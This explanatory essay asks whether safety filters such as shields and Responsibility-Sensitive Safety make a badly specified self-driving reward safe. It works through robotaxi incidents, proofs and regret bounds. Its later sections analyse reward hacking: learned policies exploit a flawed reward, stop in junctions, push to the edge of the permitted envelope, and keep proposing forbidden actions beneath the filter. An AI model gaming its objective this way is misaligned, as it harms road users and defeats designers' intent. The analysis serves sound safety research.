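# Does restricting a self-driving car's actions make a badly specified driving objective safe?

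## Driving objectives, action filters and two meanings of "safe"

A self-driving car runs software that decides, many times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake and where to steer. Much of that software learns its behaviour, often by maximising a numerical score that its developers defined, and the score may leave out much of what people expect from a driver. One common safeguard is an action filter, a separate component that checks each manoeuvre against stated safety rules and blocks those that fail, even if they would score well. The main attraction of such a filter is that engineers can prove things about it that they cannot easily prove about a neural network. People disagree about whether those proofs cover what the public means by safe driving.

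On 10 April 2026 a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at a junction in downtown Nashville and blocked traffic. It had not hit anyone, but it needed police help. Body-camera footage shows police getting into the car to move it out of a crosswalk while pedestrians walked around it, according to Officer.com's report *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic* (2026).

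A stop like this can come about in at least two ways. The learned software may drive into the junction because nothing in its score discourages this, or a safety component may halt the car there by default because it can find no better option. An onlooker could not tell which had happened. Companies have sometimes attributed such stops to caution. In Fortune (2023), Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, attributed long pauses to a "fail state" that was part of its safety design, and a Waymo spokesman said that his company's cars also stop for safety reasons. His example was a car that stopped in an intersection just before 9 a.m. and backed up traffic until staff came to move it. Neither statement establishes that an action filter, as defined below, triggered the stop.

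### What the car is trying to maximise

The rule that picks an action in each situation is the car's policy. A situation includes the car's own speed and position, the other road users and the traffic lights; an action is typically an amount of braking, acceleration or steering. In reinforcement learning, the method that most of the research on filters assumes, the policy improves by trial and error against a reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each situation. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form of the goal. The policy should maximise the expected value of

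$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken in it and $r$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose a developer writes a reward that gives a car one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 1,000 points for a collision. The car is waiting at a green light. A queue has formed beyond the stop line, and its last car is stopped 12 metres ahead, so any car that pulls up behind it will stop in the middle of the junction. Rolling forward ten metres earns ten points now, while waiting behind the line delays those points, and later points count for less. A policy that maximises this reward therefore rolls forward and blocks the cross traffic when the light changes. This happens even if the learning works correctly, because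 the reward has no term for other people's time.

The intended objective is what the people affected want from the driving, whether or not anyone has written it down. It is hard to write down, partly because its parts conflict. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a delivery truck that has stopped in the lane. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A person would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. If a developer had written down only the rule about the line, the car would have stayed behind the truck.

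A written objective is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from the intended one. The two may agree in nearly every situation. On an empty road, maximising the simple reward above would produce much the same driving as an ordinary passenger would choose, and the difference appears only at the junction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that give hard guarantees, describes two ways this can happen. A reward written by hand can overlook features or fine details. A reward learned from human feedback can miss constraints that apply rarely or only under certain conditions, because people find these hard to communicate. Leaving a junction clear is one such constraint, since it matters only when a queue has formed on the far side.

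Misspecification differs from a failure to learn. Krasowski and colleagues also point out that a policy trained on a correct reward can still be unsafe, because it can behave badly in situations unlike those in its training. A filter could in principle catch dangerous actions from either source, because it checks each action regardless of why the policy chose it.

### One decision of a filtered car

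A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a single-lane road, 50 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its sensors measure both speeds and the gap. The policy, which is rewarded for progress, proposes a gentle acceleration. The filter tests this proposal before any command reaches the motor or the brakes. Krasowski and colleagues write the test as a function $\varphi(s, a)$, which returns 1 if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in situation $s$, and 0 if it cannot. The car carries out the proposed action if the result is 1; otherwise it does something else, which is called an intervention. Here the filter's distance rule requires a gap of more than 50 metres, so the test returns 0 and the car brakes. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new sensor readings.

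Designs differ in how they produce a permitted action. Suppose the filter permits only accelerations of −1 m/s² or lower, meaning at least light braking, and the policy would choose +1 m/s² without the filter.

Under masking, the policy cannot choose a forbidden action, because the filter first works out which actions are permitted and removes the rest. The policy then makes the final choice by picking the permitted action it ranks highest, which might be −1 or −3. The drawback is that the filter must identify a large part of the permitted set before every decision. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the filter can verify only one or a few actions efficiently, the policy cannot learn properly, because it has too few actions to compare.

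Replacement discards the policy's proposed action, here +1, and substitutes a fallback that need not relate to what the policy was trying to do. The fallback may be a permitted action drawn at random or, more plausibly for a car, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking at −4 until the car stops. According to Krasowski and colleagues, such a ready-made fallback is the only feasible replacement in complex situations with little time to compute.

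Projection is also applied after an action is proposed, but it substitutes the nearest permitted action, which in this example is −1. This changes the driving as little as the rules allow. It requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations but may not exist for a choice between "turn left" and "wait".

Researchers who build filters with formal methods call them shields. They call it pre-shielding when the shield limits the available actions before the choice is made, and post-shielding when it corrects the chosen action afterwards. None of the three techniques dominates the field. Of the driving studies that Krasowski and colleagues list, seven use replacement, six masking and five projection.

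The same distance rule can make a car slow slightly or stop completely, depending on what the filter does with a rejected proposal. Robotaxis in service can stop as a fallback. According to InsideEVs, when a Waymo detects abnormal force or reaches a state from which it cannot recover, it enters a "minimal risk condition" and comes to a controlled stop while remote staff review the sensor feeds. The staff can suggest a route out but cannot drive the car, and if it remains stuck, the company may send a team to retrieve it.

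### Which actions count as safe

An action that causes no collision in the next half-second may still make a later one unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a maximum braking deceleration of 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry blocks the whole road 45 metres ahead, the car cannot hit it within the next half-second, but a crash is already certain. A filter that looked only half a second ahead would approve every action up to that point.

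Filters therefore use a stricter definition. In a given situation, the safe action set contains the actions that leave the car able to avoid every listed failure, whatever other road users do within the limits the filter assumes. At 70 metres from the lorry, holding speed for half a second leaves 60 metres, which is enough to stop in, so holding speed is in the set. At 55 metres, the same action leaves 45 metres, which is too short to stop in, so it is not in the set.

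*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM* that favours the method but also describes its drawbacks, explains how to compute the set when the model has a finite number of situations. The computation starts by marking the situations that count as failures, such as a collision, and works backwards. In each round, it marks every situation from which the surroundings can force the car into a marked one, whatever the car does. It stops when a round adds nothing new. In each unmarked situation, the car has at least one action that leads to another unmarked situation, whatever the surroundings do, so a car that starts in one and takes only such actions can avoid failure indefinitely.

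This worst-case definition sometimes allows too few actions to be useful. For such cases, the overview describes a probabilistic version. An action passes if the chance of a failure within a fixed number of steps stays below a chosen threshold, assuming the car acts as safely as it can after that action.

The definition covers "every *listed* failure", so the computation ignores any failure that nobody listed. The overview treats this separation as a merit, since the safety specification stays independent of whatever the policy is learning to achieve. The separation also means that a filter with "collision" as its only listed failure doesn't account for a blocked junction, just as the simple reward didn't.

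A practical filter verifies only part of the safe set, because exact verification is often too slow, so it sometimes rejects a harmless action. This is by design, so that it never approves a dangerous one. That guarantee holds only while the filter's model covers what happens on the road. If the vision system mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, the filter could approve a dangerous action despite its proof.

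### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must. The paper then expresses these rules mathematically, and the first gives the simplest formula.

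The worst case for a following driver is that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes a moment to react, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes less sharply than the car in front. A gap is safe if the follower still stops in time. The smallest such gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}.$$

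The symbols have the following meanings:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the response time, which passes before the rear car begins to brake.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the strongest acceleration the rear car may apply during the response time.
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking to which the rear car then commits itself. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the theory, reads it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
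- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes the front car might apply.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. At its minimum braking, it then needs 22² ÷ (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car, at its maximum braking, travels 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres before stopping, which is subtracted from the rear car's total. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, so the car following at 50 metres was too close.

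The formula lets the car guard against a future collision by checking its current gap. While the gap exceeds $d_{\min}$, the rule does not restrict the car. Once the gap falls short, RSS prescribes a "proper response". Within $\rho$ seconds the car must start braking at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder and continue until the gap is safe again, and if it has already stopped, it must not set off. The rule therefore always allows the car to stand still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds this way never rear-ends the car ahead, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than the assumed maximum. Hasuo remarks that proper responses can be quite harsh by measures other than safety, such as comfort and fuel consumption.

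The required following distance depends heavily on the parameters. With the response time of 0.3 s that Hasuo gives as an example, and everything else unchanged, it falls to about 34 metres. If the follower must assume that the front car could stop instantly, as though it had hit a wall, the 25 metres for the front car's braking distance can no longer be subtracted, and the required distance rises to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a more pessimistic assumption about the car ahead covers more of the cases that might occur but makes driving extremely defensive. At the limit, it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

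The formula also applies to the car at the green light. Suppose it is rolling towards the stationary queue at 3 m/s. It needs 3 + 1 + 5² ÷ 8, or about 7.1 metres, and it has nearly 12, so the filter lets it continue. As the gap closes, the car will have to brake, and it will stop in time, but in the middle of the junction. The filter allows this because none of the five rules covers keeping a junction clear.

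### "Safe" by the rules and "safe" to the people around

The word "safe" has two meanings here. A car is safe in the narrow sense if it breaks none of the filter's rules, and safe in the wide sense if it does no harm that people care about. Whether a filter makes a misspecified objective safe depends on which sense is meant, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between the two.

The narrow sense of "safe" does not cover every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that the car will not *cause* an accident. They accept that no car can rule out being hit, because a car surrounded by others has no move that would protect it, and a car forbidden to enter such situations could never leave the car park.

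The two meanings of "safe" may give different verdicts on a crash in Denver in August 2026. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* describes an empty Waymo that stopped in a travel lane where there was no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk. The van behind it stopped too, but the next car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers had minor injuries, and police cited the one who had failed to stop. The Waymo did not break the rule against hitting someone from behind. Whether it was safe in the wide sense depends on whether it had a good reason to stop. Waymo said that its car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross and then did so. If so, the car did what most people would want, and the fault lay with the driver who failed to stop. But the van's driver said that he had seen nobody, and if he is right, the Waymo helped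 to cause the crash without breaking any distance rule.

Advocates of filters claim safety only in the narrow sense, and usually say so. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* claims that, if the model is correct, a shield with absolute guarantees will keep the car from ever violating the specified properties. Theory also shows that, under certain conditions, a filtered policy can still find the permitted behaviour that scores best on the written reward. Critics deny that these results amount to safety in the wide sense.

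The objection has come most prominently from public officials, who judge how the cars drive and say little about their architecture. In a July 2026 letter to developers, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, complained about driverless cars that had "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters". Some of the cars had also driven into active emergency scenes, which a filter with better rules or better sensing might have prevented. But a stationary car that blocks an ambulance causes harm without a collision, and Morrison called a vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Roberto J. Gonzalez, a Miami-Dade commissioner,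 had also treated cars that freeze in traffic as a matter of public safety, according to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*.

The wide sense of "safe" has no precise boundary, and officials do not always draw it in the same place. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that Morrison classed long stops in traffic lanes as "odd but annoying" rather than as one of the more serious behaviours. The same stop may be a nuisance or a danger, depending on who is waiting behind it.

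The designers of RSS also recognize the problem. They wanted their rules to be useful as well as sound, and they warn that an overcautious reading of a driver's duties would make the car block traffic. Their example is a car that changes lanes only when it finds a gap so large that nobody else needs to adjust. Their scheme counts blocking traffic against the usefulness of the rules, whereas a fire crew stuck behind the car would count it against safety. The dispute over filters depends on how much of what people want from a driver belongs to safety in this wider sense but not in the RSS sense.

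## Theory: what a filter guarantees when the objective is wrong

Instead of using a filter, a developer could try to prevent collisions by giving them an enormous penalty in the reward. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) explain in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* why this works badly when collisions are very rare.

### Why developers move collisions out of the reward

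The paper's example is a car learning to overtake. An attempt without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well it went, and an accident scores −r. If a policy has an accident with probability p, accidents lower its average score by about pr. With a penalty of 1,000 points, a reckless policy that crashes once in 100,000 attempts loses an average of 0.01 points per attempt to crashes. If its recklessness adds 0.02 points per attempt because it completes more overtakes, it outscores a careful policy that never crashes, and the learning algorithm will favour it. To prevent this, the penalty must be much larger than 1/p, where p is the highest accident probability the developer will tolerate. The paper suggests p = 10⁻⁹, which puts the penalty well above a billion.

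A penalty of that size makes learning very noisy. The algorithm works out from sampled attempts which changes to the policy would raise the average score, and it needs more samples the more the scores vary. For a penalty of 1/p or more, the paper shows that the variance of the score is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2 .$$

With r = 1/p this variance equals 1/p, or one billion, whereas scores between −1 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1. Just measuring the average score of one fixed policy to within about 0.1 points would take 10⁹ ÷ 0.1² = 10¹¹ attempts. Accidents happen on average once in a billion attempts, so nearly all of those attempts would contain none. Engineers often reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline from each score, but the paper argues that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

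The argument applies to a penalty given only when the car crashes. A developer could instead penalise short gaps, which occur far more often than crashes and so give a steadier signal. But the developer would then need to define how short is too short at each speed, and a formula that does this, such as the RSS distance, could itself be used as a filter.

The paper's solution splits the policy in two. A learned part chooses "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that is not learned then looks for the path over the next second that best fits these desires while obeying hard constraints. The path must stay on the road and not come close to where other vehicles will be at about the same time. Because the planner enforces these constraints, the learned part does not have to be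 trained through experience to treat crashes as bad.

The paper describes a trial of this design on a stretch of road where two streams of traffic merge and some cars from each side must cross to the other. The reward covered the success and smoothness of the merge and the comfort of other drivers. The car therefore had to learn consideration for others from the reward, and if a developer had left it out of the reward, the hard constraints would not have restored it. The paper presents the trial as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, so it illustrates the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

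The same rarity makes testing difficult. In their later paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and ask for a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even a car that averaged one fatality per billion hours would have at least a 13% chance of finishing the test without one, and its result would then look the same as that of a car that never kills anyone. A proof about the planner's rules avoids this problem, at least for the part of the system it covers.

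Mobileye's leaders still hold that learning from data is a poor way to deal with rare dangers. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) write that real learning systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements, much slower progress than classical theory predicts. Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), calls more data and computing power useful but "too slow" for reaching very low error rates in rare, safety-critical scenarios. It proposes separating the discovery of failures from their repair, with help from an in-house software agent. Both are opinion pieces from a company that sells an alternative. Even if they are right about rare events, that is a reason to take collisions out of the learning problem, but it gives no assurance about whatever remains in the reward.

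Mobileye appears to accept that restricting a car's actions leaves part of the problem unsolved. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the company is developing a slower layer for judging context, separate from fast, safety-critical decisions. The article gives the example of a school pickup zone, where a human driver reads the whole scene and may slow down or wait even though there is room to proceed.

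### What Oh and colleagues prove

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under certain conditions, the best policy learned with a filter is as good as the best safe policy of any kind. Researchers had commonly assumed that a filter makes learning harder and the final driving worse. The result is the strongest theoretical argument for filters, but "good" here means scoring well on the written reward.

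Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the safe action set from the previous section, in situation $s$, and let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the car carries out when the policy proposes $a$. A perfect filter has two properties:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, whatever the policy proposes.
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

It therefore stops every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, which is why the authors also call it "least-restrictive".

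Their main idea is to treat the filter as part of the car's surroundings. In this filtered decision process, the policy may propose any action $a$ in situation $s$, but the car carries out the corrected action $\phi(s,a)$. The reward is therefore $r(s,\phi(s,a))$, and the probabilities of the next situation also depend on $\phi(s,a)$. This means the car never carries out a dangerous action during training. If the policy proposes to accelerate towards a stationary lorry, the car may brake instead, and the policy receives the reward for braking.

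Besides some technical assumptions, the proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time. It also assumes that every drive begins in a situation from which the car can still avoid failure, and that rewards stay within fixed limits. The reward function and the probabilities of what happens next must also stay the same over time.

Under these assumptions the car never reaches a listed failure, even while it is still learning. Any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one, as long as its usual technical conditions still hold. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter also achieves a value within ε of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

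The proof of this last part rests on a simple observation. Suppose the policy can propose accelerations of +1, 0, −1, −2 or −3 m/s², and the filter permits only the last three and changes the others to −1. Trying all five proposals produces only three different results, so the best of the five is also the best of the three permitted actions. In general, if $V(s)$ is the best achievable value from situation $s$, and $s'$ is the next situation, then

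$$V(s)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

The middle expression describes the filtered process, in which the policy may propose any action. The last expression describes a driver who knows the safety rules and considers only safe actions. Because later rewards count for less, an equation of this form has only one solution, so the best values in the two problems are equal. The learned policy also has the same value in both, since the filter turns its proposals into the same actions during training and on the road.

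These assumptions are hard to meet in real traffic. Practical filters block some harmless actions. The proof still holds for such a filter if it keeps the car inside the smaller set of situations it can verify as safe, but the resulting policy is then the best only among those the filter permits. Models of this type require predicting other road users from the current situation alone, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) doubt is possible. The proof also assumes that the filter knows the true situation. Mobileye measures perception failures separately from driving-policy failures, and the theorem does not cover perception failures.

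However, the theorem would not correct an error in the reward even if every assumption held. The same function $r$ appears in both expressions above, and the proof requires only that it be bounded and unchanging, so the proof also works for a function that rewards the car for blocking junctions. If $r$ counts metres of progress and ignores cross traffic, the theorem guarantees that successful learning leads to the best collision-free way of accumulating metres, even when this means stopping in a junction.

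The recommendation to train and deploy with the most permissive safety filter available is good advice if the reward is right, because any harmless action that the filter blocks might have been the best one. If the reward is wrong, a permissive filter also leaves the policy more ways to act on the error. A stricter filter might block some of them, but only by luck, because its purpose is to prevent collisions.

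*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of cases in which learning systems met their objectives in unintended ways, distinguishes two kinds of case. In some, the reward is flawed, and the remedy is to change it. In others, the reward is reasonable but the environment lacks a constraint, and the remedy is to add one, as a filter does. The review describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy. For example, if a car enters a junction when its exit is blocked, a developer could fix the fault by adding the rule "do not enter unless the exit is clear" to the filter. But the developer would first have to notice that the rule was missing, and could then correct the reward instead.

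### The tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for learning under safety constraints. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for moving quickly along a circle and staying close to it, and it had to avoid crossing the surrounding wall.

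An exact filter would have been impractical to compute because the car's observations had at least 40 dimensions, so the experiments used two approximations, both with a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and it allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a stop without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves.

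The comparison methods were a standard learning algorithm, whose training episodes ended at any violation, and a method that permits expected violations up to a limit. Each method ran with five random seeds. With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations on either task, even during training. The value-based filter allowed some because the network made mistakes, but fewer than either method without a filter. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the others. On the Circle task, the car learned faster and scored clearly higher with the rollout-based filter, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

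These results support the theorem in a favourable setting, with no other traffic and nobody inconvenienced by stopping. The tests also measured performance by the reward the policy was trained to maximise. A fault in that reward would not have lowered the scores, so the tests provide no evidence about misspecified objectives.

### How much a wrong objective can still cost

The theorem identifies which policy a filtered car will tend towards, and a short calculation can limit how bad that policy is by the intended objective. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ by the written objective and $J_i(\pi)$ its value by the intended one. Suppose the two values differ by at most $e$ for every policy that the filter permits. Let $\pi_w$ be the best permitted policy by the written objective and $\pi_i$ the best by the intended one. Then

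$$J_i(\pi_w)\;\ge\;J_w(\pi_w)-e\;\ge\;J_w(\pi_i)-e\;\ge\;J_i(\pi_i)-2e .$$

The first and last steps each use the limit on disagreement, and the middle step holds because no permitted policy scores higher than $\pi_w$ on the written objective. So the regret, the value lost on the intended objective, is at most 2e. If learning ends ε below the best written value, the regret is at most 2e + ε.

A developer may find it easier to limit the error in a single step. If the two rewards differ by at most $d$ at every step, the discounted differences add up to at most $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = d/(1-\gamma)$, and the regret is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. With $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 2, or 200 times the error in one step, so small errors can matter a great deal if they persist in the same direction.

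The filter helps because $e$ needs to cover only the permitted policies. Without a filter, $e$ would also have to cover policies that crash, and a written objective may be most wrong about those. But $e$ measures disagreement with an objective that nobody has fully written down, so a developer cannot calculate it directly. The bound is also relative to the best *permitted* policy, so it leaves out any loss from forbidding what people would most want.

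In an example with invented values, a car has a green light at a junction, but a queue has formed on the far side. The car could cut into the next lane, which is still moving, but the gap there is too short by the filter's rules. It could also roll forward and stop in the box, the area that drivers must keep clear, or wait behind the line.

| Option | Written objective | Intended objective | Filter |
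|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cut into the unsafe gap | 12 | −1,000 | Blocks |
| Stop in the box | 10 | −8 | Permits |
| Wait behind the line | 4 | 4 | Permits |

Without the filter, the car cuts into the gap because that action has the highest written score, 12. Waiting would have scored 4 under the intended objective, so the regret is 4 − (−1,000) = 1,004. With the filter, the car stops in the box, the remaining action with the highest written score, and the regret is 4 − (−8) = 12. The filter removes almost 99% of the regret at this junction without correcting the written objective.

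The objectives disagree by at most 18 points on the two permitted options, so the regret bound is 36. Subtracting 9 from every written score changes no ranking but reduces the largest disagreement to 9 and the bound to 18, much closer to the true regret of 12.

### Many small losses and one large one

The filter removes a smaller share of the total regret once we account for how often each situation occurs. If a fleet passes through a million junctions, there might be 1,000 where the objective favours stopping in the box behind a queue and no gap is available, and another 10 where the car has all three options. Without a filter, the total regret is 1,000 × 12 + 10 × 1,004 = 22,040. With the filter, the car stops in the box at all 1,010 junctions, and the total is 12,120. The filter prevents every dangerous manoeuvre but reduces total regret by only 45%.

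These figures depend on the invented frequencies, but the break-even point does not. Taking one unsafe gap adds about as much loss as blocking 84 junctions (1,004 ÷ 12 ≈ 84). If the car has more than 84 chances to block a junction for each chance to take an unsafe gap, most of the loss comes from behaviour that the filter permits.

Many people would object to adding deaths and delays together, because a death is unacceptable no matter how many drivers avoid arriving a minute late. On this view, safety comes first, and convenience matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. Oh and colleagues build a similar priority into their definitions by requiring the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They criticise methods that limit only the expected number of violations, because such methods can still permit a rare catastrophe.

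The objection is a good reason not to accept additional crashes in exchange for smoother traffic, but it is harder to apply consistently when setting the filter's rules. The designers of RSS gave some weight to delay when they rejected the most pessimistic assumptions about other drivers. Some obstruction is also a serious harm, as when a stationary car holds up an ambulance. Even if one accepts the objection completely and counts serious harms separately from traffic delays, the filter deals with the serious harms and leaves the 1,010 blocked junctions, so someone still has to correct the written objective to remove them.

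### Does a restricted set of actions prevent reward hacking?

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high written reward in a way that its designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set such that

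$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, an improvement in the written reward can never make things worse by the intended one.

A reward can leave something out without becoming hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each room equally. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two policies. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which the owner would not. Roughly, an omission is harmless here if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing that remains. A driving reward would rarely meet this condition, since it may omit courtesy, keeping junctions clear and the needs of emergency crews all at once.

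The main theorem is much less encouraging. It applies to any set of policies that has "volume", meaning that the set contains some policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward supplies the weights. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of all policies that come close to the highest written reward, so training a policy to score well on that reward does not avoid the problem.

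The theorem does not apply directly to filtered policies, which leaves open whether a filter avoids its conclusion. Every filtered policy gives the blocked actions a probability of zero, so these policies take up no volume in the space of all policies, like a sheet of paper in a room.

The theorem still applies if one treats the filter as part of the car's surroundings, as Oh and colleagues do. The policy can then propose any action with any probability, so the set of policies again covers the whole space. The theorem holds however the surroundings respond to an action, even if proposing to accelerate leads to braking. A filtered car's written and intended objectives are therefore hackable unless they rank all filtered policies identically or one of the objectives rates all those policies equally. This conclusion follows from the two papers together, though neither states it. It requires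 a finite number of situations and actions, so for a real car one would have to round speeds and positions to a grid.

The result is more favorable for policies that never choose at random. A finite model has only finitely many of these, and Skalse and colleagues prove that every intended reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. However, the reward a developer writes down is not guaranteed to be such a proxy. In the junction example, the written and intended objectives are a hackable pair even with only the two permitted options, because the box scores higher under the written objective and waiting scores higher under the intended one.

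The paper acknowledges that unhackability is a very strict standard. Two objectives count as hackable even if they differ only trivially, or only on policies that no learning algorithm would ever find. The paper cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. A later paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), also calls the definition "particularly strict". It obtains a positive result for a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

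The theorem therefore shows that a filter will not normally make two different objectives agree, and the regret bound limits the loss their disagreement can cause. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies, controlling how hard the system optimises, or not relying on reward maximisation. An action filter limits the possible policies, but to prevent reward hacking it would have to exclude those on which the objectives disagree, and a collision filter excludes only some of them.

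### Why a reward for speed leads to the edge of the envelope

If the reward always increases with speed, and nothing else in it favours slowing down, the highest permitted speed earns the most reward. The policy will therefore tend to drive at the limit of the envelope, which is the set of actions and situations that the filter permits.

The RSS formula shows roughly how far this can be from ordinary driving. Consider a car 50 metres behind a stationary queue, with the same parameters as in the previous section. At speed $v$ it needs a gap of $v + 1 + (v+2)^2/8$ metres, so the filter allows any speed up to about 14.6 m/s (53 km/h). A driver with passengers might prefer to approach at 10 m/s, which needs only 29 metres. A policy rewarded for progress chooses 14.6 m/s because it covers the distance sooner, and then has to brake firmly.

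This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes as a source of reward hacking. An objective may correlate well with what the designer wants until a system optimises it strongly. When a car is crawling along an empty road, going faster is usually better by both the specified and the intended objective. As the car approaches the queue, the specified objective still rewards extra speed, but the ride gets worse. Without a filter, the policy might keep speeding up until the car crashes. The filter stops it at the edge of the envelope, but the best speed by the intended objective may lie well inside that edge.

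Driving at the limit of what the filter allows also leaves no margin for error. The previous section's example gave a safe following distance of 56.5 metres at 20 m/s, assuming that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and the required distance rises to 61.5 metres. A car that normally follows at 70 metres would still have room, but one that has learned to follow at exactly 56.5 metres would be 5 metres short in the worst case. The filter's assumptions therefore need to be more accurate for a policy that maximises speed than for one whose objective also rewards caution.

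The choice of fallback affects how closely the policy approaches the limit. If the filter brakes hard whenever the policy proposes a forbidden action, the car loses progress each time, so training with the filter rewards staying just inside the boundary. If the filter substitutes the nearest permitted action, the policy isn't penalized for proposing too much speed. It can keep proposing more than the filter allows while the filter holds the car at the limit, and the car could then exceed the limit if anyone later removes the filter. A policy trained without the filter may behave even worse. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such policies kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides, which made the system oscillate.

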